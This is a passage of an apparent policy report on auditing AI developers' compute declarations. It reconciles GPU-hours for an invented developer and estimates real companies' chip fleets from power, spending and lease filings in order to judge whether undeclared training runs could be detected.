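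### How large a gap is too large

Marlow's residual is 7% of its available hours. Whether a given percentage is tolerable depends on the fleet, because the thresholds are fixed amounts of computation. One H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so:

**Largest hidden run = unexplained share of the year × number of chips × 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP**

For a million chips, an unexplained 1% comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table gives the smallest unexplained share that could hold a run at each threshold. Marlow counts as 130,000 chips because 40,000 of its chips operated for only half the year.

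| Chips, full year | Share that could hold 10^25 FLOP | Share that could hold 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 130,000 (Marlow) | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

The largest developers are already at or past the bottom row of this table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. As a fleet grows, the records have to become more accurate for a hidden run of the same size to remain detectable.

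Financial auditors have no fixed rule for materiality, but they commonly start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, or 0.5% to 1% of revenue or assets. An auditor who applied 1% to Marlow's GPU-hours would ignore differences of up to 11.4 million hours, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold. At 5%, the tolerance would be 57 million hours, nearly enough for a run at California's threshold. For a company with a million chips, even a 1% tolerance would be large enough to hide a run at California's threshold.

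Auditors also set a much lower level, often about a twentieth of materiality, below which they call a difference clearly trivial and leave it off their list of errors. With materiality at 1%, that level is 0.05%. To rule out a run at the EU's threshold on a million chips, the auditor could leave no more than 0.08% of the hours unexplained in total, which is close to the level that financial auditors treat as clearly trivial.

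That precision may be out of reach. A GPU-hour is easy to define for a metered rented server, but clocks differ, logs fail, and engineers move machines between projects without telling anyone. Measurement error leaves similar unexplained amounts in nuclear plants' material accounts. A large fleet could easily have a residual of 1% without any hidden run. The auditor would then need a way to show that the unexplained hours couldn't have been used together.

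### Whether a run needs connected chips

A developer might reply that a total of unexplained hours proves very little. In the ordinary training method, each chip works on part of a batch of data, and all the chips then combine their results to update the model before starting the next batch. This happens every few seconds, so one slow link delays them all. Ten idle minutes on one server and an hour on another, scattered over a year, could not support a training run.

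The reply is partly right about gaps that really are short and scattered. A chip needs time to load its part of the model before it can do useful training, and it has to save its progress before another job takes over. An auditor with hourly logs for each server could reasonably disregard gaps of a few minutes.

But the number of connected chips a run needs falls quickly as the developer allows it more time. The sizes below assume 40% utilisation.

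| Length of run | H100s for 10^25 FLOP | H100s for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,700 | 97,500 |
| 90 days | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| 180 days | 1,600 | 16,200 |
| One year | 800 | 8,000 |

From July, Marlow has 150,000 chips. A run at the EU's threshold would occupy about 2% of them for 90 days. The reply works better for California's threshold, because it's hard to lose track of 32,500 connected chips for three months. But a developer willing to wait a year would need only 8,000 chips to reach that threshold.

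The chips needn't all be in one building either. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, according to its December 2023 technical report. This was frontier-scale training, but it used fast links on Google's own network. Researchers have also tried training over slow links. In DiLoCo, a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, several groups of chips train copies of a model separately for hundreds of steps before combining their changes. With eight groups, it did as well as ordinary training on a standard language dataset while exchanging 500 times less data, though the models were small.

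In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines across three continents. Utilisation was between 36% and 41%, about the rate assumed for Marlow. The run used roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold, so it doesn't establish that a frontier-scale run would work as well over ordinary internet connections. Together with Google's experience, though, it undermines the idea that a developer needs one large cluster. Marlow has at least three sites and could rent good links between them. CoreWeave says it built a fibre network between its data centres in North America and Europe partly for training, and it offers customers connections of up to 400 gigabits per second.

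Baker and colleagues allow for this possibility, since their scheme has to rule out large decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer notifying the EU of a run spread over several sites might have to describe the network connecting them. An auditor can also check bills for network capacity as another outside record, although methods that exchange less data lead to smaller bills.

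Gaps scattered through a declaration could also come from a single job in the data centre. Marlow could run one hidden job on 8,000 neighbouring chips for a year, then add a little to the reported hours of every other project. The auditor would find small discrepancies everywhere and might conclude that no chips had been free for long enough to train a model. The argument about connected chips needs evidence of where and when the unexplained hours fell, which annual totals don't provide.

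### Balances by cluster and by month

The auditor can get some of that evidence by doing the same subtraction for each cluster. In one version of the example, Marlow's 80.2 million unexplained hours divide among the clusters as follows:

| Cluster | Available, millions | Explained, millions | Residual, millions | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 owned | 525.6 | 515.0 | 10.6 | 2.0% |
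| 40,000 owned, from July | 176.6 | 172.0 | 4.6 | 2.6% |
| 50,000 rented | 438.0 | 373.0 | 65.0 | 14.8% |

The problem is clearly in the rented cluster, and monthly figures narrow it further. If 60 million of the 65 million hours fall in March and April, about 41,000 of the 50,000 chips were busy for those two months with no declared purpose, and they could have performed 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Thousands of small errors could have explained the annual total, but the monthly figures look like a large training run or a missing set of logs. The auditor can ask the cloud company which it was.

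Separate balances also limit where a developer can claim to have done its declared work. The 40,000 chips in the July cluster provided 29.8 million GPU-hours that month. If Marlow assigned 35 million hours of a declared run to them in July, the balance would be negative, and the auditor would know that some of the work took place elsewhere or never happened. An auditor who checked only the annual total could miss such a claim.

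A careful developer would spread a hidden run out so that no single figure stood out. It could use about 7% of each cluster every month. On the rented cluster, that would be 2.5 million hours in a 30-day month, equivalent to 3,500 chips running all month. The run might still be detected because the errors all have the same sign. When an honest company records a March job in April, the March residual is too high and the April residual is too low by the same amount, so the error disappears over a few months. Hours used by a hidden run are not offset in later months. The auditor should therefore keep a running total for each cluster and be more concerned about a small residual that keeps growing than about a large one that reverses the next month.

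However, finer balances don't reduce the total compute that a developer could divert gradually. If the auditor accepted an unexplained 2% in each cluster every month, Marlow could still divert 23 million GPU-hours over the year, or 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, without exceeding the limit in any cluster or month. To prevent this, the auditor would need a limit for the year as well as for each month.

Network traffic data, which the invoices and asset register do not contain, would help to distinguish many small errors from one job. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies can estimate a customer's computation from activity data, including the traffic between chips and between servers, instead of multiplying peak speed by hours. If 3,500 chips exchanged data at regular intervals for months, they were probably working on the same task.

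### Runs booked as experiments or serving

All these checks concern hours that Marlow failed to explain. Marlow could also hide a run by booking it to a declared use, such as its 290 million GPU-hours of experiments, much as it could by inventing idle time. If 70 million of those hours went to an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP, the residual wouldn't change. A run at the EU's threshold would use only 2.4% of the experiment hours. Monthly balances wouldn't expose either run, as long as Marlow recorded the hours under the right cluster and month.

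Hiding a run in the hours declared for serving customers is slightly riskier. Marlow charges by the amount of text its models process, so an auditor could compare the 310 million declared hours with customers' bills and look for months in which the chips seemed unusually slow. The comparison would be rough because efficiency changes with each model, and a run at the EU's threshold would again need only 2.3% of those hours. Experiments are harder to check this way because they have no customers or agreed output, and many of them fail.

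Rules on what counts as development can make this worse. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would let developers leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. They argue that these exclusions would let developers hide much of their work from regulators. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say that figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

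Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the computation that goes into a model, including discarded versions, and to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify it. For a reconciliation, the declaration has to include even exempt hours. If Marlow could leave out a tenth of its experiments, another 29 million legitimate GPU-hours would be added to the residual, and the auditor couldn't distinguish them from a hidden run.

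An itemised report would at least require Marlow to divide 290 million hours into named experiments, each with dates and a cluster. An auditor could then pick some of the largest and ask for their code and results. To test whether the work was what Marlow said, Baker and colleagues propose having secure chips outside the developer's control repeat parts of the declared computation. Inspectors would then compare how much computation the declared work should have taken with an estimate of how much was used, based on sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues say that this still poses unsolved technical problems. Without checking the computation itself, an auditor can use the business records to set an upper limit on how much Marlow computed in the year, but not to distinguish an experiment from a training run under another name.

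## What outsiders have reconstructed from bills, power figures and filings

An auditor inside Marlow would have invoices, logs and cloud bills. Outsiders have none of these for real developers, but the research group Epoch AI has used public evidence to estimate how many chips those developers had available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers five of the largest developers. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to 1.74 million for OpenAI. These figures measure capacity, so they include chips that may have been idle.

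Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip fleet twice, once from electricity data and once from financial data. Comparing the two estimates is a small test of whether records kept for different purposes are consistent with the same fleet.

### OpenAI's power and its cloud bill

OpenAI rents almost all of its chips. In 2025 it published the power capacity of the data centres it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the last figure into chips, Epoch AI had to judge whether it meant total power, which includes cooling, or IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. It put a 90% chance on IT power, partly because total power would imply surprisingly few chips. An auditor should be wary of that argument, since it uses the expected answer to interpret the evidence. After allowing for rounding and possible mistakes in OpenAI's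 number, Epoch AI estimated 1.95 gigawatts, with a 90% interval from 1.44 to 2.29.

Converting power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips drew the power. OpenAI mostly rents on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumed that chips stay in the fleet and that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling shortly before. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the peak speed. So 1.95 gigawatts would power 1.34 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI's estimated mix gives 1.74 million.

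The other method starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. An annual bill reflects the average fleet over the year, and OpenAI's fleet was growing fast. Epoch AI therefore used the two totals to estimate OpenAI's spending rate at the end of each year, then converted those rates into chip numbers using prices at the time. If spending grew by a steady percentage, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 an hour each, that would pay for about 1.6 million H100-equivalents running around the clock, which is close to Epoch AI's result.

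| OpenAI's fleet in H100-equivalents | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two medians are 6% apart for 2025, but for 2024 the spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate, although the intervals overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe the fleet on a particular date, while the spending method requires guessing how spending rose between annual totals.

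If OpenAI had paid for another million chips and left them out of its power figure, the two estimates for 2025 would probably have disagreed. An extra 100,000 would have gone unnoticed, because the medians already differ by that much. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for twelve training runs at California's threshold.

Both records also come from OpenAI, so they are less independent than they look. OpenAI published the power figure. According to Epoch AI, the 2024 spending total comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so the last quarter was a projection. If OpenAI had wanted to hide a cluster, it could have left that cluster out of both records. An auditor would ask Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply the chips, to confirm what they provided.

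In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia says that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI is nearly certain that this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. The statement confirms that OpenAI was a very large user, but Nvidia gave no percentage, so it can't be used to tell whether OpenAI had closer to 1.2 million chips or 2.2 million.

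### Anthropic's power and its cloud bill

The power and spending figures match less closely for Anthropic. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% of OpenAI's bill.

This mismatch matters because a developer with more power than its bill accounts for might have chips that somebody else is paying for, or that it has left out of the bill. Epoch AI offers more ordinary explanations: Anthropic's fleet may have grown mostly late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or less efficient, or the two figures may follow different accounting rules. Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing makes it possible to test some of these explanations.

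The filing supports the idea that Anthropic's compute spending grew late in the year. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the reported $6.8 billion for the full year is on the same basis, it spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much. *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the filing by the commentator Michael Parekh, gives ratios of compute cost to revenue for two quarters. Together with the half-year totals, these ratios imply that Anthropic spent about $0.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that this growth has continued, with a bill of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.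 At that pace, records only a few months apart can differ widely.

However, OpenAI was growing too. Anthropic's bill for the first quarter of 2026 was $13.5 billion at an annual rate, about 55% of the $24 billion a year that OpenAI was probably spending at the end of 2025. Late growth therefore closes less than half of the gap between 42% and 75%, even though Anthropic's figure is from a slightly later quarter, which raises the percentage.

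Differences in efficiency close little of the remaining gap. About half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, an Amazon-designed chip that provides 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 977 for Anthropic's other chips. But OpenAI also had many older chips, and Epoch AI's medians work out to 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Anthropic and about 890 for OpenAI. Anthropic still had 68% as much computing capacity as OpenAI after the conversion from power.

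Anthropic would have had to pay about a fifth less per unit than OpenAI to buy 68% of OpenAI's capacity with 55% of its bill. That is believable, because Anthropic rents Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which tend to cost less than Nvidia's chips. Late growth and lower prices could therefore explain the whole mismatch without any missing chips. But outsiders do not know what Anthropic paid, so an auditor cannot tell from these figures whether any chips are missing.

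OpenAI's memo could also be wrong about Anthropic's power. Epoch AI put that power at between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts. At 1.0 gigawatts, Anthropic would have had 53% as much power as OpenAI, which is close to the ratio of the bills after allowing for late growth. But OpenAI had a reason to understate a rival's power to its own investors. If it did, Anthropic had more power than the memo stated, and the mismatch was larger.

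Evidence from individual sites favours the higher estimate. Epoch AI puts about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, at an Indiana campus that Amazon is widely reported to have built for Anthropic. A Mississippi site that Anthropic probably uses has about 200,000 more H100-equivalents. If Anthropic's capacity had been only 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, and these two sites would have left about 60,000 for all the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. Epoch AI considers those numbers significant and estimates a total of 1.19 million, with an interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million.

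An auditor could resolve this mismatch with two confirmations, one from Amazon and one from Google, listing chips by type and date. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 rests on spending alone, because Epoch found no power figure for that date. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether there is a mismatch for that date too.

### What CoreWeave's filings imply about Meta

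A supplier's accounts can show the most a customer could have bought, even if they never name the customer. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for cloud capacity through the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's chief executive said the capacity would come online in 2026, but did not say how quickly.

CoreWeave reported about $2 billion of revenue in its filing for the first quarter of 2026. One customer accounted for 45% of it and another for 20%, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI identifies the two large customers as Microsoft and OpenAI. If that is right, Meta's purchases came to at most $200 million in the quarter, an annual rate of $800 million, which is about a third of the full rate under its contract.

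Epoch AI assumes that Meta pays about $1.34 for an hour of H100-equivalent capacity. At that price, $200 million buys about 150 million GPU-hours, enough for two training runs at California's threshold. Meta could have bought that much in a single quarter without CoreWeave having to report it as a large customer.

The cap also depends on who the two customers are. Microsoft is the safer identification, because it has long been CoreWeave's dominant customer, and the customer with 45% of the quarter's revenue had provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If Meta were the customer with 20%, it would have been paying $1.6 billion a year, twice the supposed cap. An auditor with access to CoreWeave's customer list could identify both customers.

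This method gets weaker as a supplier grows, because 10% of a larger revenue pays for more chips. It also covers only one supplier at a time. Meta had reported deals with Google, Oracle and Nebius as well, and the deals with all four suppliers might together be worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year. Epoch AI gave a 25% chance that none of this capacity was running at the end of 2025.

A developer's own filing can be harder to use than its supplier's. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, disclosed that two expense lines for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. Those lines combine chip rental with the running costs and depreciation of SpaceX's own buildings and networks, so Epoch AI could only guess that the company was renting between 30,000 and 120,000 H100-equivalents. It was much more confident in its figure of 554,000 for the company's own data centres near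 Memphis, because SpaceX had stated how many chips each phase contained.

### The share of research compute that goes to final runs

Even an accurate fleet estimate does not show how the chips were used. Epoch AI tried to estimate this for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's reported compute costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted research as $2 billion, for a combined research and training total of $5 billion.

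It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, the ones that produced the models OpenAI released or announced between about March 2024 and March 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Values in the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $400 million. It estimated that all the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the research and training total.

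Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used those disclosures to repeat the exercise in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
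| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares for the Chinese companies are rough estimates. Denain and Wu estimated the operations used to train each published model and converted them into dollars, assuming a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers, so any computing on its own machines would lower the true share of final runs.

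The percentages are shares of spending. As Denain and Wu note, final runs probably took a larger share of the computing operations, because engineers keep the chips busy during a big run, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Even if the final runs' share at OpenAI were doubled, four-fifths of its research and training compute would be left for other work.

That other work includes small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data and, as Denain and Wu mention, training models that the company never releases. Nobody observed these activities. The estimate adds up the runs behind known models and counts the remaining compute as other work, so it would count an undeclared run as other work too.

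A training run at California's threshold would fit easily within the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training outside its final runs. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, it would cost about $140 million, or 3% of that sum. MiniMax and Z.ai are far smaller, but they also spent enough outside their final runs to cover several runs at the EU's threshold. At 25% utilisation, in the middle of Denain and Wu's range, each would cost about $22 million. MiniMax's $109 million would pay for nearly five, and Z.ai's $189 million for about eight.

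According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, whereas research and training had taken nearly three-quarters the year before. Total compute grew so much that the research share, though a smaller fraction, was worth more in 2025, at about $8 billion. A training run at California's compute threshold would have used less than 2% of that $8 billion.

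### DeepSeek-V3's declared hours

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, has published something close to a compute declaration for a single run. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 lists 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is 1,361 hours per chip, or 57 days. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, or 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's statement that pretraining finished in less than two months.

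The size of the model provides another check. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Spread over the pretraining hours, that is about 35% of an H800's 16-bit peak, or half that share of its 8-bit peak. Since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, its utilisation was modest and the hours are believable. However, all these inputs come from DeepSeek.

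The stated 2,048 chips would have had ample capacity for the DeepSeek-V3 run, which used 16% of the 17.9 million GPU-hours they provide in a year. At the same speed, the other 15 million hours would yield about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold. DeepSeek did not claim to account for those hours, and states in its report that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek did not say that 2,048 chips were all it had. In a 2024 paper, its engineers had already described a separate cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis replied within days that the number was about right but the chips were not all H100s. It believed High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared about 10,000 H800s, 10,000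 H100s and 30,000 H20s, which are much slower at training. Neither Wang nor SemiAnalysis published invoices or serial numbers.

DeepSeek's declared run is compatible with all of these inventories. It would use about 3% of the chip-hours available in a year from 10,000 chips, or 0.6% from 50,000. People who disputed whether the run really cost under $6 million were often arguing about how many chips DeepSeek had, but a developer can report one run correctly and own 25 times as many chips as that run used.

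In June 2025 Reuters quoted an American official as saying that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite export controls. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* reporting that training its reasoning model, R1, took about 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s and cost $294,000. It also acknowledged using A100s for preparatory work. There are still only estimates and allegations about the size of DeepSeek's whole fleet.

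### How large an omission outsiders could notice

If OpenAI had declared a fleet of one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an outsider would have had good grounds to challenge it, because that figure is below the 90% intervals of both estimates. A declaration of 1.5 million would have fallen inside both intervals. If the true number had been 1.74 million, the undeclared 240,000 H100-equivalents could have performed about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for around thirty training runs at California's threshold.

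Searching the world's chips for the missing ones would not help much either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 million to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. An outsider cannot tell whether any of the other four to eight million were in a warehouse or in an undeclared cluster. The five largest frontier developers, including Google's and Meta's AI divisions, probably used less than half of the running capacity, and a developer could rent undeclared chips from the rest.

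The sales figures have gaps. Epoch AI bases them mainly on the revenue of chip sellers, who often deliver to a server assembler rather than the final user. It counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them and leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China. It groups the owners of a significant minority of the world's chips as "Other".

Developers' incentives to publish figures would also change under a compute limit. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity while raising money, when a large number helps. If regulators used the same figure to check a declaration, a developer hiding compute would prefer to publish a smaller number or none. Securities law would still require listed companies such as CoreWeave to report their revenue and largest customers, so that evidence would be harder to withhold.

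## How leasing moves chips out of a developer's accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so an auditor would find few of them in either company's asset register. The rental may still appear elsewhere in the accounts, depending on the kind of contract.

### Leases and service contracts

Under American accounting rules, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period. Control means that the customer receives nearly all the benefit of the asset during that time and decides how to use it. If Marlow, the invented developer, rents 50,000 chips in particular racks and nobody else may run work on them, the contract is probably a lease. If the cloud company can move Marlow's work to other chips whenever that would be profitable, Marlow is buying a service.

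A lease that closely resembles a purchase is a finance lease. A lease qualifies if the customer will own the asset at the end or is almost certain to buy it, if the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life, or if the rent is worth nearly as much as the asset. Companies commonly take "most" to mean at least 75% and "nearly as much" to mean at least 90%. A lease also qualifies if the equipment is too specialised for the owner to use in any other way. All other leases are operating leases.

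| Contract | Asset in the user's books | Liability | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The chips, at cost | Any loan | Depreciation, and interest on the loan |
| Finance lease | A right to use the chips | Present value of the rent still due | Amortisation and interest |
| Operating lease of more than a year | A right to use the chips | Present value of the rent still due | Rent, usually the same each year |
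| Cloud service contract | None, apart from payments in advance | Unpaid bills | The cost of the service as the customer receives it |

At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, Marlow pays $876 million a year for its rented chips. Under a three-year lease, that rent has a present value of about $2.3 billion at 6% interest, and Marlow records an asset and a liability of that size. Under a service contract for the same chips at the same price, it records neither. It also records neither under a lease whose rent depends entirely on the hours it uses, because the rules leave such payments out of the liability. International rules no longer separate finance leases from operating leases in the customer's books, but they too keep service contracts off the balance sheet.

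Classifying a contract as a lease or a service takes judgement, and one company may have both. On Microsoft's October 2026 results call, its finance chief, Amy Hood, mentioned both "GPU lease deliveries" and "GPU-as-a-service contracts" from outside suppliers, according to the transcript, *Microsoft Corporation*. An auditor who asked Microsoft only for its leases could miss the service contracts.

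### Microsoft's longer-lived data centres

Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was raising the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, which affected how it would classify future leases. Under a common test, a lease on a new building is a finance lease if it runs for at least 75% of the building's assumed life. Microsoft's change raises that minimum from 11¼ years to 18¾. A new 15-year lease now covers 60% of the assumed life instead of all of it, and can therefore be an operating lease even if the building and the rent are the same as before.

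Microsoft's finance leases had an average of 13 years left in June 2025, according to *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, part of its annual report. New leases of similar length would fall between the two limits. Some would still be finance leases, because the rent is worth nearly as much as the building.

Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capital spending when the lease begins, but excludes operating leases. It therefore cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed (CFO Dive, 2026). Its forecast for the next quarter was also about $6 billion below analysts' expectations (The Standard, 2026).

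The $15 billion that Microsoft cut from its forecast was for leases on buildings, but an outsider who estimates chips from capital spending could easily mistake it for a cut in processors. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to June went on short-lived equipment, mostly processors. An outsider who applied that share to the $15 billion would infer that Microsoft had dropped $10 billion of processors, or 250,000 chips at Marlow's price of $40,000 each. In October Microsoft lowered the forecast again, to about $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This second cut did reflect a delay in equipment, but an outsider could not tell from the totals alone how the two cuts differed.

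A lease enters the balance sheet only when the customer can start using the asset. Before that, the customer reports it in a note to its accounts. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun came to $92.7 billion in June 2025 and $329.1 billion a year later. Microsoft added $132.5 billion in the last quarter of that year, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high* (2026). It still owed about $114 billion in payments on leases that had already begun.

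Most of the leases that have yet to begin are for data centres. They start between Microsoft's 2027 and 2033 financial years and last from one to 20 years. BTW Media points out that some still depend on contractual conditions, so Microsoft may not owe the full amount. The note doesn't list sites, lessors or megawatts. An auditor could learn from it that Microsoft expects far more capacity, but not how many chips that capacity will hold or who will own them.

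### From Dell to IREN to Microsoft

IREN is an Australian company that runs data centres and rents out Nvidia chips. In November 2025 it agreed to provide Microsoft with Nvidia GB300 chips for five years, for about $9.7 billion, at four data centres in Childress, Texas. An IREN subsidiary agreed to buy $5.8 billion of chips and related equipment from Dell Marketing L.P., and IREN guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity* (2025). The company that supplies Microsoft is also an IREN subsidiary, IE US Hardware 3, according to w.media's *Neocloud provider Iren secures US$9.7bn AI cloud deal with Microsoft* (2025). An auditor who searched Dell's customer list for Microsoft would not find these chips.

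The four buildings have about 200 megawatts for computing equipment. If a GB300 draws at least the 2,090 watts that Epoch AI assumed for the older GB200, the buildings can power at most about 95,000 chips. Each company in the chain keeps different records of the chips.

| Company | Records it would normally keep |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sale to Dell or to a manufacturer that assembles servers for Dell |
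| Dell | Order from IREN's subsidiary, invoices, delivery notes, server serial numbers |
| IREN and its subsidiaries | Purchase cost, location, money received from Microsoft, hours supplied |
| Microsoft | Payments to IREN, and either a lease or a service expense |
| A customer of Microsoft's cloud | A bill from Microsoft, probably with no mention of IREN |

If IREN's contract with Microsoft is for a service, IREN lists the chips as its equipment and Microsoft records only an expense. A regulator who counted chips from the users' balance sheets would miss these chips. Under an operating lease, IREN still lists the chips, but Microsoft also records a right to use them, so adding the two companies' assets would count the chips twice. Under a finance lease, IREN would normally remove the chips from its equipment and record the rent it expects to receive.

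IREN and Microsoft should apply the same definition of a lease, but each judges for itself whether the contract meets it. If IREN treated the contract as a finance lease and Microsoft treated it as a service, neither company would record the chips as equipment, or a right to use them, on its balance sheet.

IREN's results suggest that the Microsoft contract may be an operating lease. In the quarter to September 2026, IREN earned $135 million from AI cloud services and $65 million from AI cloud leasing, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Microsoft accepted the first of the four buildings, Horizon 1, in August. If Horizon 1 accounts for a quarter of the contract, its rent is about $40 million a month, and $65 million would be around seven weeks' rent. That is consistent with leasing revenue starting in August, although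 other customers' payments could add up to the same figure.

The payments also come at different times from the compute they buy. Microsoft pays 20% of the contract value for each batch of chips before delivery, and IREN credits that money against its bills after the second year. An auditor who estimated compute from a single year's payments would therefore overestimate it before delivery and underestimate it once the credits began.

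Microsoft also uses some of its chips to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI says its estimate of OpenAI's fleet probably leaves these chips out. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, or by 50% at most. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines, so the rules for a compute declaration have to assign the computing time on them to one of the two companies.

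Nvidia is also a customer of IREN. In May 2026, IREN announced a five-year, $3.4 billion contract to supply capacity for Nvidia's internal work, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). An estimate of Nvidia's computing capacity that excluded every chip it had sold would omit this capacity.

### Special-purpose vehicles

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that investors set up to own particular assets and lease them to a user. It borrows against the assets and the expected rent, and its lenders usually have no claim on the user's property. Under American rules, the user must include the vehicle in its accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and bears a significant share of the gains or losses. Otherwise the user records only its lease, any stake it holds in the vehicle and any guarantee it has given.

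Meta used such a vehicle to finance Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Under the deal it announced in October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners committed to fund about $27 billion of development costs, and the bond investor PIMCO and others bought debt to pay for much of this. Meta leases the buildings for four years at first, with options to extend.

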